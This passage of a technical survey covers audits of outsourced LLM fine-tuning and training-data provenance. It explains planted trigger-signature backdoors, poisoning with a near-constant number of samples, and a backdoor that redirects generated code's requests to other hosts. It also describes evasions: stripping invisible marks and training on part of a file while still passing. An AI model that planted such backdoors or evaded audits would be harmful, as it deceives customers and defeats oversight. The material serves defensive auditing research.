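| Passes through the data | Honest models that fail at r = 10% | Honest models that fail at r = 50% |
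|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| 2 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 3 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| 4 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 5 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The paper's column of verdicts does not follow the 10% rule. It marks a rate of 0.02 as a detection for one model and a rate of 0.04 as a miss for another. The main text's claim that activation exceeds 50% on every dataset within three passes is also overstated, since Llama never got above 39% on the Japanese summaries.

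A customer who orders a single pass, which is common for large files, should therefore expect honest training to fail the test sometimes. The exact share of failures is hard to know because the rows probably describe the same 14 runs at different stages, and a job planned as one pass may use a different learning-rate schedule from the one used in the first fifth of a longer job.

The number of planted examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma on recipe files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With one or two planted examples, the activation rate was 0 at every size. With five or 50, it was 1.00 at every size, given enough passes. They report no results for three or four. These results suggest that the planted examples' share of the file does not matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found the same for harmful triggers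 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in GPT-3.5-turbo, which was trained through OpenAI's service. The absolute number of trigger examples mostly determined whether the model learned the behaviour, even as the amount of clean data changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service as customers. They ordered fine-tunes of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, separately on 1,500 recipes and 1,500 maths problems, with three passes over the data each time. All four resulting models produced the signature every time, and they concluded that OpenAI performs the service as stated. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI trained on the planted examples, but weaker evidence that it trained on the rest of the file, because a model trained on only part of the file might also produce the signature.

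#### From activation rates to error rates

An activation rate is not yet an error rate. If each of ten queries independently produces the signature with probability a, the chance that an honest model falls short of m matches is

```
Pr[fail] = Pr[ X < m ],   X ~ Binomial(10, a)
```

For Llama on the Japanese summaries, a is 0.36. The model fails about 1% of the time (0.64¹⁰) if one match is enough, and about 73% of the time if the customer wants five. The queries are not quite independent here either, because the customer draws them from only 36 planted examples, of which 13 work. Calculating for ten draws without repeats gives 0.5% and 76%, so assuming independence makes little difference.

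A model that would pass on the full set of queries can also fail when tested on only ten. After one epoch of training on SQuAD, Gemma had an activation rate of 0.12, just above the 10% threshold. At that rate, there is a 28% chance of seeing no activations in ten queries.

These percentages account for chance variation in querying one finished model, but not in training it. Each activation rate comes from a single training run, so neither the table nor more queries to the same model can show whether another seed would have given Llama a rate of 0.36 again, or 0.60, or 0.

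To account for randomness in training, the customer has to count how many honest runs fail the test. At r = 10%, none of the 14 five-pass runs failed, which gives an upper bound of about 19% on the false-accusation rate, because a test that failed 19% of honest models would still pass 14 in a row about 5% of the time. At r = 50%, one of the 14 failed, and the upper bound rises to about 30%. These bounds apply only to a customer whose job resembles a random pick from the same mixture of datasets and models. For a customer with a file of Japanese news, only two of the 14 runs are relevant.

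The paper calculates one of vTune's two error rates to be about 10⁻⁴⁵. It measures the other by experiment, and the results cannot show that this rate is below 19%. Readers who see only the first number could easily mistake it for the error rate of the whole test.

### The pass ratio and providers who train on part of the data

Asking for more than one match guards against a provider who trains on only part of the file to save money. If the only possible cheat were a provider who did no training, the customer should ask for a single match, because a guesser would still have a negligible chance of passing and honest providers would almost never fail.

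Zhang and colleagues calculate this provider's chance of passing as follows. The file has K examples, of which N are planted. The provider cannot tell which ones are planted and trains on M examples chosen at random. The number of planted examples among them, B, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

```
Pr[B = k] = C(N, k) × C(K − N, M − k) / C(K, M)
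```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The paper assumes that the provider passes only if B is at least rN, meaning that a planted example the provider left out will not produce the signature.

The table shows the formula's results for a file of 10,000 examples, 50 of them planted, alongside the number of honest five-pass models that would fail.

| Share of matches required | Honest models that fail | Chance of passing after training on 10% of the file | 25% | 50% | 75% |
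|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10% (5 matches) | 0 of 14 | 57% | 99.8% | about 100% | about 100% |
| r = 50% (25 matches) | 1 of 14 | about 0% | 0.01% | 56% | about 100% |
| r = 80% (40 matches) | 3 of 14 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.001% | 26% |

Raising r catches more providers who skip training but also fails more honest models. At the 10% setting used in the main experiments, almost everyone who trains on only a quarter of the file passes. At 80%, nearly all providers who skip half the work fail, but so do three of the 14 honest models. The appendix suggests that customers could ask for at least 50%.

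However, the assumption behind the formula conflicts with the paper's other results. The planted examples all teach the same rule, to begin with the signature when the question ends in the trigger. The file also contains the original version of each copied example, with neither phrase, so a model that fits both versions has to use the trigger to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 prompts without the trigger and saw no signatures. A model that has learned this rule should apply it to any question that ends in the trigger, including those the provider left out of training.

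The recipe experiments suggest that five examples are enough for a model to learn to produce the signature. If so, a provider who keeps 25 of the 50 planted examples will return a model that produces the signature for all 50. The provider passes whenever the random subset contains at least five planted examples, and the first row of the table applies at every value of r. A provider who trained on a quarter of the recipes would pass 99.8% of the time, even if the customer required a perfect score. Raising r would fail more honest providers and catch almost no additional cheats.

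This argument has a gap, because the recipe experiments measured activation on planted examples that were in the training file, and vTune reports no test on planted examples that the provider had omitted. Five examples are also clearly not enough for every dataset, since 36 produced an activation rate of only 0.36 for Llama on the Japanese summaries. On such a dataset, leaving out half the file might well lower the rate. But an honest model already fails there at r = 50%, so the customer could not tell an honest provider from one that left out half the file.

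Jin and colleagues, who propose a rival method, are slightly too harsh when they write that vTune catches only providers who skip fine-tuning and use the base model. A provider who trained on 1% of the 10,000 recipes would get five planted examples about once in 7,000 attempts, and so would nearly always fail. But the criticism seems right for a provider who does a quarter of the work. It also limits what the OpenAI runs can show, because the customer would expect a perfect activation rate from full training and possibly from much less.

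The weakness comes from using one signature for everything. A customer could instead plant ten different trigger and signature pairs with five examples each. A provider who trained on half the file would keep all five examples of a given pair only about 3% of the time, so if a model needs all five to learn a pair, an honest model should learn many more pairs than a half-trained one. If three examples were enough, the half-trained model would learn about half the pairs, which the customer could still distinguish from all ten. Drawing the signatures independently would also make the binomial formula valid for a cheat who guesses each one. The drawback is that each pair would have barely enough examples to be learned, so the customer would need new honest runs to measure how many pairs a fully trained model misses.

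### What others have done with the idea since

Three of vTune's four authors work at Ritual, a company that builds infrastructure for decentralised AI. Ritual proposes to use the same signatures to prove who made a model, which it calls *verifiable provenance*. A developer plants a signature before releasing the weights, and later looks for it in other companies' products. Finding the signature cleared the provider in the original setting, but here it counts against the company under test. The calculated error is therefore the false accusation and the measured error is the missed violation, which is better for the accused. The developer's problem is that further training may erase the signature. Ritual lists this as an open question, along with whether a signature survives when someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

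*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) applies the combination of trigger and signature to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It aims to detect whether a provider trains on private documents that its model looked up while answering a customer. The auditor puts a marker with a random code into a document and adds an instruction to the query, telling the model to insert a certain sequence after the first clause of its answer if the document contains the marker. The sequence can be a row of emoji, an odd run of punctuation or a string of capital letters. As in Ritual's scheme, a model that has learned to respond to the trigger with the signature is evidence that the provider trained on the documents.

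Other researchers try to catch the partial trainer by checking the training itself. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider seals a record of every training step before the auditor picks some steps at random and repeats them. If 10 of 200 steps are invalid and the auditor checks 10, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 41%. This calculation requires no assumption about what the model learned. Even an honest provider's steps may not match exactly when repeated, because different hardware rounds differently. *OVIG* (2026) therefore limits how far an honest repeat may drift, while Xia and colleagues controlled the arithmetic tightly enough to reproduce 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their auditor needs the provider's saved training states and batches of data, whereas a vTune customer needs only the finished model and about ten queries.

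## Randomisation and exact checking in place of the unknown distribution

The random choice that makes one of vTune's error rates calculable can also help data owners who have no contract with the developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove a general rule for such cases. If the provider cooperates, an auditor can also check the training computation itself by rerunning parts of it or asking for a cryptographic proof.

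### The rank lemma

Suppose a news publisher wants to tell later whether a developer trained on a certain article. Before the article goes online, the publisher draws an item x uniformly at random from a set X and adds it to the page. Researchers call such a planted item a canary. When the developer releases its model f, the publisher computes the model's loss on every member of X and ranks the members from lowest loss to highest, so rank 1 is the item the model predicts best. If x has rank k or better, the publisher concludes that the developer trained on the article.

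The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on x, so a false accusation is a Type-1 error. The rank lemma limits its probability. If x is uniform on X and independent of f, then

```
Pr[ rank(f, x, X) ≤ k ] ≤ k / |X|
```

To prove it, take any single model f that training without x could have produced. Its losses put the members of X in a fixed order, and at most k of them can have rank k or better. The publisher's draw had nothing to do with f, so x is equally likely to be any member of X, and the chance that it is one of those k is at most k/|X|. The overall error rate is the average of this chance over all the models that training could have produced:

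```
Pr[ rank ≤ k ] = average over f of ( Pr over x [ rank(f, x, X) ≤ k ] )
               ≤ average over f of ( k/|X| )
               = k/|X|
```

The honest-training distribution still enters through the average over f, but it doesn't affect the bound because k/|X| is the same for every f.

In the counting step, ties must either count against the publisher or be broken at random. Otherwise, a model that gave every item the same loss would put them all in joint first place, and a publisher who counted that as rank 1 would accuse every time.

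### A nine-digit identifier

In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, the publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article, so X has a billion members. A publisher who accepts a false-accusation rate of 1% can accuse the developer if the true number ranks in the top 10 million. If it ranks first, the p-value is one in a billion.

Computing a billion losses takes a lot of queries, so the publisher may prefer to compare the true number with 999 others drawn at random. Under the null hypothesis, all 1,000 numbers are interchangeable, and the true one ranks first with probability 1/1,000. The p-value therefore can't go below 0.1%, however well the model has memorised the number.

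One number in one article probably leaves only a faint trace. A publisher with many articles can add up faint traces, provided that each article gets its own independent draw. Among 1,000 articles, about 10 of the true numbers should land in the top 1% by luck. If 30 do, the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. (Unlike the trials in vTune, these draws really are independent, for any given model.)

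The bound k/|X| applies to the error rate of the whole procedure, which includes the publisher's draw as well as the training. The error rate for a particular item can be far higher. Suppose one number ranks as the most familiar in half of all honestly trained models. A publisher who drew that number, and who accuses only at rank 1, would accuse an honest developer at least half the time. The lemma still holds, because the publisher had only a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing it.

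A test without a random draw has no such protection. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a text that the developer hasn't trained on, where the model's loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A rule that treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would wrongly flag the first text half the time, but an auditor who tried the rule only on the other unseen texts would estimate its error rate as zero.

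### Harry Potter and the independence assumption

The lemma requires a uniform draw, and many natural comparisons lack one. A publisher might compare an old article with articles written after the developer stopped collecting data. The newer articles mention newer events, so a model can predict them less accurately even if it was not trained on the old one. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts has a similar problem, because the published version is usually more polished and complete.

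Even if x is drawn uniformly, the lemma can fail when publishing x changes the rest of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example. Suppose that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was an equally likely title. Years later, a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data and trains only on freely licensed text such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis is true, since the developer did not train on the books. But Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne the wizard, so the model will almost certainly assign a higher probability to the real text than to the same text with the other name.

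With 100 names on the list, the lemma would seem to limit the false-accusation rate to 1% for an accusation at rank 1, but the true rate would be close to 100%. For each name on the list, a proper calculation would require replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web, along with everything the books inspired, and then retraining the model.

A canary avoids this if it carries no information that anyone would repeat. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest a random string in the page's code that browsers don't display. A visible article number is riskier because other sites may cite it, and a model could then learn the number without the article. Hiding the string doesn't help against sites that copy the whole page, including its code. A good rank is therefore evidence that the string got into the training data, but possibly through a copy that the developer had no reason to link to the publisher.

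None of this helps with texts that are already public. Their owners can still try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a rough bound on the false-accusation rate in that case, which is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because only one continuation is likely, while two or three sentences of a news story have an enormous number of alternatives. But nobody can count the alternatives, and the bound assumes that they are all about equally likely. The argument is reasonable for long passages, but it doesn't give the owner an error rate set by the test's design to show a court.

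### Invisible marks in the text

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025; presented at ICML 2026) built a canary test for fine-tuned models that needs only the model's text output, described in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. Their canaries consist of Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen, so the visible text is unchanged. Each canary has a cue and a reply. The document's owner repeatedly inserts the cue between the words of one part of the document and the reply between the words of the next part. To audit a model, the owner prompts it with a passage containing the cue and checks whether the reply appears in the output.

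A trusted third party gives the owner K marks. The owner picks one at random, uses it in every document and keeps the others unused. At the audit, the owner tries all K marks in the same documents and ranks them by how often the model produces the reply. By the rank lemma, the false-accusation rate is at most k/K. The owner also has to register the chosen mark before publication, in a sealed form that nobody can alter. Otherwise the owner could wait for the model, see which mark scored best and claim to have used that one.

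Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on blog posts, poems and news stories, usually with 40 marked documents out of 1,000. They tested five marks for each of the six combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning a separate model for each mark. They compared these marks with 99 unused ones, whose replies never appeared in the models' responses to more than 100,000 prompts. They could detect 29 of the 30 real marks, which they report in the abstract as a 96.7% detection rate at a 0% false-positive rate.

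Li and colleagues observed a rate of 0%, but the design guarantees only that the rate is at most 1%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 unused marks. Their experiment also fell slightly short of the design because they tried each unused mark on only one of the five models, picked at random, so each model was tested with about 20. A real audit would have to try all 99 on the suspect model.

### The order of the training data as a source of chance

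A developer who planted nothing may still have a record of a random draw, because developers normally shuffle their data before training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that shuffle to test whether one model descends from another. Language models predict recent training examples better than older ones. If a suspect's model is a fine-tune of the developer's, it should therefore assign slightly higher probability to examples from late in the developer's training than to early ones.

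The test statistic is the rank correlation between each example's position in the training order and the probability that the suspect's model gives it. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect's model is independent of the developer's training run. The real order is then just one random shuffle among many, and the developer can compare it with m new ones:

```
p = (1 + number of new shuffles with at least as high a correlation) / (m + 1)
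```

The rank lemma applies here too, with orderings in place of identifiers. It holds whatever data the developer used and however the suspect trained. For very small p-values, Kuditipudi and colleagues replaced the shuffles with a standard approximation to the distribution of a rank correlation.

They tried the test on 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo models, two families whose training data and order are public. The models had between 1 and 12 billion weights, and other people had fine-tuned them in various ways. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of queries. With a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 315,000 examples to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

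The test also found an error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities follow the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The meaning of a rejection depends on who uses the test. A developer who suspects a licence breach would treat it as proof of guilt, so the test limits false accusations. A customer who ordered a fine-tune of a Pythia model would treat it as a sign that the provider used the right base, so the test limits missed violations. But the customer would learn little from it about their own file. In principle, they could shuffle that file and look for its order in the returned model, but if the provider's software shuffles it again, they no longer know the order.

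When the developer has only text that the suspect published, Kuditipudi and colleagues retrain the last part of the developer's model on reshuffled data and check whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. An exact p-value is possible here too, but every shuffle requires a training run, and even 99 copies can't produce a p-value below 1%. They instead used a bell-curve approximation, which relies on an assumption about how retrained models vary. For one OLMo model with 7 billion weights, three versions trained on different shuffles already existed, so they could compare one with the other two. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.14%, but the middle half of the trials ranged from 0.0001% to 6%.

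### Power still depends on training

In each of these tests, the random draw limits how often the test flags a developer who did not train on the item, but not how often it misses one who did. If a model trained on a canary learns nothing about it, the canary's rank is as random as if the developer had never seen it, and the test detects the violation with probability at most k/|X|. To find out how often a model learns enough for the test to detect the violation, someone has to train models.

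The invisible marks show how much this can vary. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the reply after Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 news stories.

| Marked stories | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| 50 | 77.2% | 89.8% |

An owner who had tested 30 marked stories on Llama would badly overestimate the chance of a reply from Mistral. The size of the rest of the dataset also has an erratic effect. With 40 marked stories, Mistral's rate was about 25% in a dataset of 1,000, 74% in one of 3,000 and about 25% again in one of 9,000. Li and colleagues suspect that this is mostly due to chance in small fine-tunes.

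They also estimated the probability of missing a whole marked collection. If each prompt produces the reply with probability p, and the prompts are independent, the probability that all n prompts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For Mistral with 40 marked news stories, this came to about 10⁻²⁵. But one of the five models in this setting never produced the reply, and its mark was the only one of the 30 that could not be detected. The prompts are not independent, because a model that hasn't learned the mark will fail on all of them. One failure in five runs is a poor estimate of the miss rate, but it is much better evidence than the calculated 10⁻²⁵.

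Llama's worst mark on the poems was also a near miss. It averaged 0.37 replies over three repetitions of the test, and since replies are counted in whole numbers, at least one repetition must have had none.

The order test missed three of the Pythia fine-tunes, with p-values above 10⁻⁵, because they had become much worse at predicting the original training data. Their losses were 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the base models. Someone can apparently escape the test by damaging the model, but most people who copy a model would want to avoid that.

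The invisible marks are easier to escape, because a developer can remove them completely by stripping zero-width characters from the training data. This causes missed violations but can't raise the false-accusation rate. A false accusation could arise if a third party learned an owner's mark and inserted it into unrelated data that a developer then used in good faith. Li and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this attack.

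### Rerunning the training

A provider who keeps good records can let the auditor check the work directly. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer save the model's weights at intervals and log the examples and settings used in each step. The auditor loads one set of saved weights, repeats the steps that follow and compares the result with the next saved set. Jia and colleagues argue that forging such a log by working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as honest training.

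The log specifies the starting weights and the order of the examples, which removes most of the randomness that made the honest-training distribution hard to handle. The auditor therefore doesn't need to consider what other seeds might have produced. Only rounding differences between machines remain, so the auditor has to decide how close a repeated run must come to the saved weights.

No formula gives that tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that it comes from the noise people observed when they repeated computations on different hardware. The same paper points out that a single distance summarises a huge number of weights, so several different sets of weights can pass the check, which a dishonest trainer could exploit.

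*PoTS*, which checks single training steps for backdoors, sets its tolerance at a quantile of the distances between the auditor's own repeated runs. If that were the 99th percentile, 1% of honest steps would fail. An auditor who checked 100 steps and accused the trainer if any failed would then accuse about 63% of honest trainers, assuming independent failures. PoTS also requires the trainer and the auditor to use identical hardware, which narrows the spread of distances but rules out many auditors.

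Jin and colleagues tested whether a tolerance for rounding differences would let harmful changes through. In their system, AFTUNE, the provider records the state of the model at the edges of blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps, and secure hardware later repeats the blocks that the customer picks. They searched for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a backdoor or flip a chosen answer. Even in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training, these changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so a tolerance set between the two should accept honest training and catch these changes.

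The system also checks the finished model's answers, but this check worked less well. Small changes to the model's internal signals could alter an answer while staying within or near the range of honest bfloat16 rounding, so no threshold could separate these changes from honest rounding without many false accusations. With the more precise float32 format, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the problem disappeared.

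AFTUNE adds 14% to 36% to the training time of language models, depending on the model and the size of the blocks. As in ReplayAudit, the customer can calculate the chance of picking a bad block, but whether that block exceeds the tolerance has to be measured. ReplayAudit avoids the tolerance by controlling the arithmetic, but the provider has to control it throughout the whole job.

### Cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning

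A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation followed the agreed steps without revealing the weights or the data. *VeriLoRA*, which Liao, Wang and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, applies this method to adapter fine-tuning. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves every operation in the training step, from the model's predictions to the weight updates.

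The proof turns each operation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the auditor picks a random point from a set F, a false claim passes with probability at most d/|F|. In VeriLoRA, F has about 2²⁵⁴ members, or 3 × 10⁷⁶. A trillion such checks with degrees of up to 1,000 would let a cheat through with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. The real protocol uses polynomials in many variables, which have a similar bound, and assumes that nobody can break the commitments. The chance that an honest provider's proof fails is negligible for the same kind of reason. Both error rates can be calculated, and neither depends on what the model learned.

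The proofs make training much slower. On one Nvidia A100 chip, a proof for a batch of a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for the slowest model with 13 billion. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, but they report 0.89 seconds for the 3-billion model without a proof, which makes it about 140-fold. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 examples would take two weeks instead of two and a half hours. Checking a proof takes 1.87 seconds, longer than the training step it verifies, so it is no faster for the customer than retraining, but the customer doesn't need the weights.

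Akgül and colleagues report shorter proving times, 17 to 31 seconds per adapter step. They fold the proofs for all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a customer can check in under 200 milliseconds. Their method replaces the usual arithmetic with approximations that suit the proofs, and the resulting models are slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher.

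Such a proof shows that the provider followed the agreed training procedure. If someone put a backdoor in the agreed training file, faithful training will install it and the proof will still be valid. The provider could also train one model correctly and then answer the customer's queries with another, so Jin and colleagues check both the training and the answers.

As of October 2026, full proofs are still too slow for large jobs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the whole training process "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type. In their method, the provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the provider proves only the model's loss on them. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training. Timed separately, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1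 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification took less than half a second.

In this scheme, the auditor has to fix an acceptance band for the loss before seeing the result. The proof rules out a false report of the loss, but it doesn't show which losses honest training would produce.

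## Estimating an error rate by training many models

To set an acceptance band for the loss or a pass mark for the product-manual exam, a customer has to know what results honest training produces. A customer with the data and the recipe can find out by training models honestly and counting how many fail the test.

### The procedure

```
1. Fix the recipe R, the test, its threshold and the number of runs n.
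2. For i = 1 to n:
     draw a fresh seed s_i (and fresh data D_i, if the rate is to cover many jobs)
     train f_i = Train(D_i, R, s_i, h_i)
     run the whole test on f_i and record whether it finds against the trainer
3. Let x be the number of honest models that failed.
4. Compute the upper bound u from x and n.
```

A customer who audits a single job uses the same file in every training run, because the promise specifies that file. A company that expects to review hundreds of fine-tunes draws new data for each run, which gives it an average error rate over jobs of that kind.

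Step 1 has to come first because an auditor who has seen the scores can always find a threshold that no honest model fails. Fixing n in advance matters too, because an auditor who keeps training models until the bound looks good enough is also choosing the result.

The same loop measures missed violations if step 2 uses a dishonest procedure, such as training on half the file.

### The exact bound

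The obvious estimate of the false-accusation rate is x/n. If no honest model fails, the estimate is zero, and so is the usual bell-curve margin of error, even after two runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. It is the rate u at which a count of x or lower would still occur 5% of the time:

```
Pr[ Binomial(n, u) ≤ x ] = 0.05
```

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give the solution in a form that most statistics software can evaluate, u = Beta⁻¹(0.95; x + 1, n − x). If x is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

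```
u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Honest models trained | Upper bound if none fails | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Studies of random seeds often use five runs, but five runs without a failure are still compatible with a test that wrongly flags 45% of honest trainers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 runs without a failure, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. With no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n. An auditor who allows for one failure needs 473 runs to show that the rate is below 1%.

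These are the minimum numbers of runs, and a good test can easily fail to demonstrate the target rate with so few. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 runs without a failure is only 22%. An auditor who wants to show a rate below 1% should therefore use a test with a true rate well below 1%, or do more runs.

### Thresholds set from honest runs

Often the auditor has no threshold in advance. A natural choice is the worst result among the honest models. Suppose that high scores count against the provider, and the auditor sets the threshold at the highest of n honest scores. If the provider is honest too, and all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the provider's score exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if ties are possible. The false-accusation rate is therefore at most 5% with 19 honest runs and at most 1%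 with 99.

This looks much cheaper than the 59 and 299 runs in the table, but the guarantee is weaker. The 1/(n + 1) rule averages over all the sets of honest models that the auditor might have trained. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may be little comfort to someone who has one reference set and must use it repeatedly, because the set may be unlucky. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the chance that a particular threshold accuses more than a share r of honest trainers is

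```
Pr[ rate > r ] = (1 − r)^n
```

With 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the threshold leads the auditor to accuse more than 5% of honest trainers, and a 14% chance that it leads the auditor to accuse more than 10%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 runs, the same number as before. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a small share of reference sets, chosen in advance.

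A guarantee about the average error rate is reasonable for a customer who will audit one provider once. An auditor judging many providers against the same honest models should use the stronger guarantee, because one unlucky threshold affects every verdict. The auditor can also train a second batch of honest models after setting the threshold and count how many fail, which measures the error rate of that particular threshold. In either case, the provider's honest model must come from the same recipe as the auditor's, or the scores are not exchangeable.

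### Very small p-values

The ranking also gives a p-value, by the same formula as in the test of training order, with honest models in place of new shuffles. If b of the n honest models score at least as badly as the provider's, then

```
p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)
```

With n honest runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so twenty runs cannot produce a p-value below about 4.8%, however extreme the provider's score is.

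Many people compute b/n instead, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the Type-1 error rate. With n continuous scores and a significance level of α, the actual rate is (⌊nα⌋ + 1)/(n + 1), where ⌊nα⌋ is nα rounded down. An auditor with 20 honest runs who rejects when b/n is at most 5% would accuse 9.5% of honest trainers. With a 1% level, the auditor would still accuse 4.8%.

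The mistake gets worse when the auditor runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example from genetics, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 random shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a "p-value" of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. Someone who screened 30,000 models from a public hub against 1,000 honest ones would have the same problem.

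Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran into a related problem with a method for finding the kinds of question on which a model makes more errors. The method compares real patterns with shuffled decoys, but even if no decoy scores above a threshold, chance could still produce a pattern that does. When they shuffled the errors on one benchmark so that no real pattern remained, the method still selected something in 22.6% of trials with 100 decoys and in 9.8% with 1,000.

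An auditor who reports a much smaller p-value than ranking a few models' scores allows has usually fitted a curve to the honest scores. Suppose 20 honest models average 70 on the exam with a standard deviation of 10, and the provider's model scores 35. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a p-value of 0.02%, about 200 times lower than the smallest p-value possible from ranking the provider's model among the honest ones.

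That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the mean and standard deviation are exact, though they are estimated from only 20 runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in both raises the p-value to about 0.14%. The second is that the scores still follow the bell curve in a region where the auditor has no data. If one honest run in 50 collapses to a very low score, the true p-value is about 2%, but a set of 20 runs will include no collapses 67% of the time, so no calculation with the 20 scores can rule this out.

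Assuming a bell curve is safer when a theorem supports it. The test in *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds up signals from many steps of a training method that injects noise of known size, and the normalised sum approaches a bell curve as the number of terms grows. There is no such theorem for a model's exam score after ordinary fine-tuning.

### A study with 320 clean models

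Fatih Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026) reports one of the few audits of fine-tuned models with enough honest training runs for a useful bound on an error rate. Bulut considers a team that orders a fine-tune from a supplier and wants to know whether the model does anything the team didn't ask for. The null hypothesis is that the fine-tune is clean, so flagging a clean one is a Type-1 error.

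The audit examines the fine-tuned model's weights without running any text through the model. A script subtracts the base model's weights from them and works out which tokens the change affects most. It writes the results on one page of 80 rows, along with how often clean reference models show the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a short brief describing the order, and gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the fine-tune does something security-relevant outside the brief. A score above 50 counts as a flag.

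The main backdoor changes where generated code sends its web requests. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, the model replaces a host name ending in ".test" with one ending in ".invalid". A row on one such model's page shows that fine-tuning made "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test". Fine-tuning did not do this in any of 22 clean reference models.

Bulut ran 1,520 fine-tunings of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights. To measure the rate of false accusations, he trained 320 clean models, each with its own seed and training data. He fixed the script, the prompt, the threshold and the standard for success before building the test set. Success meant at most 9 flags among the 320 models, the highest count that keeps the upper bound on the false-accusation rate below 5%.

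GPT-6 Astra flagged 7 of the 320 models, or 2.2%, with an upper bound of 4.07%. Any threshold between 21 and 59 would have given the same result, because none of these models scored in that range. An earlier pilot flagged none of 21 clean models, but with so few models the upper bound is 13%.

| Fine-tuned models, 270 million weights | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, but trained on tasks that openly ask for ".invalid" hosts (two kinds) | 2 of 320 and 3 of 320 |
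| Redirect to ".invalid", the main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a tracking host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules that another AI model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Harmless hidden rules | 0 of 16 |
| Adapters with the main backdoor | 0 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 |

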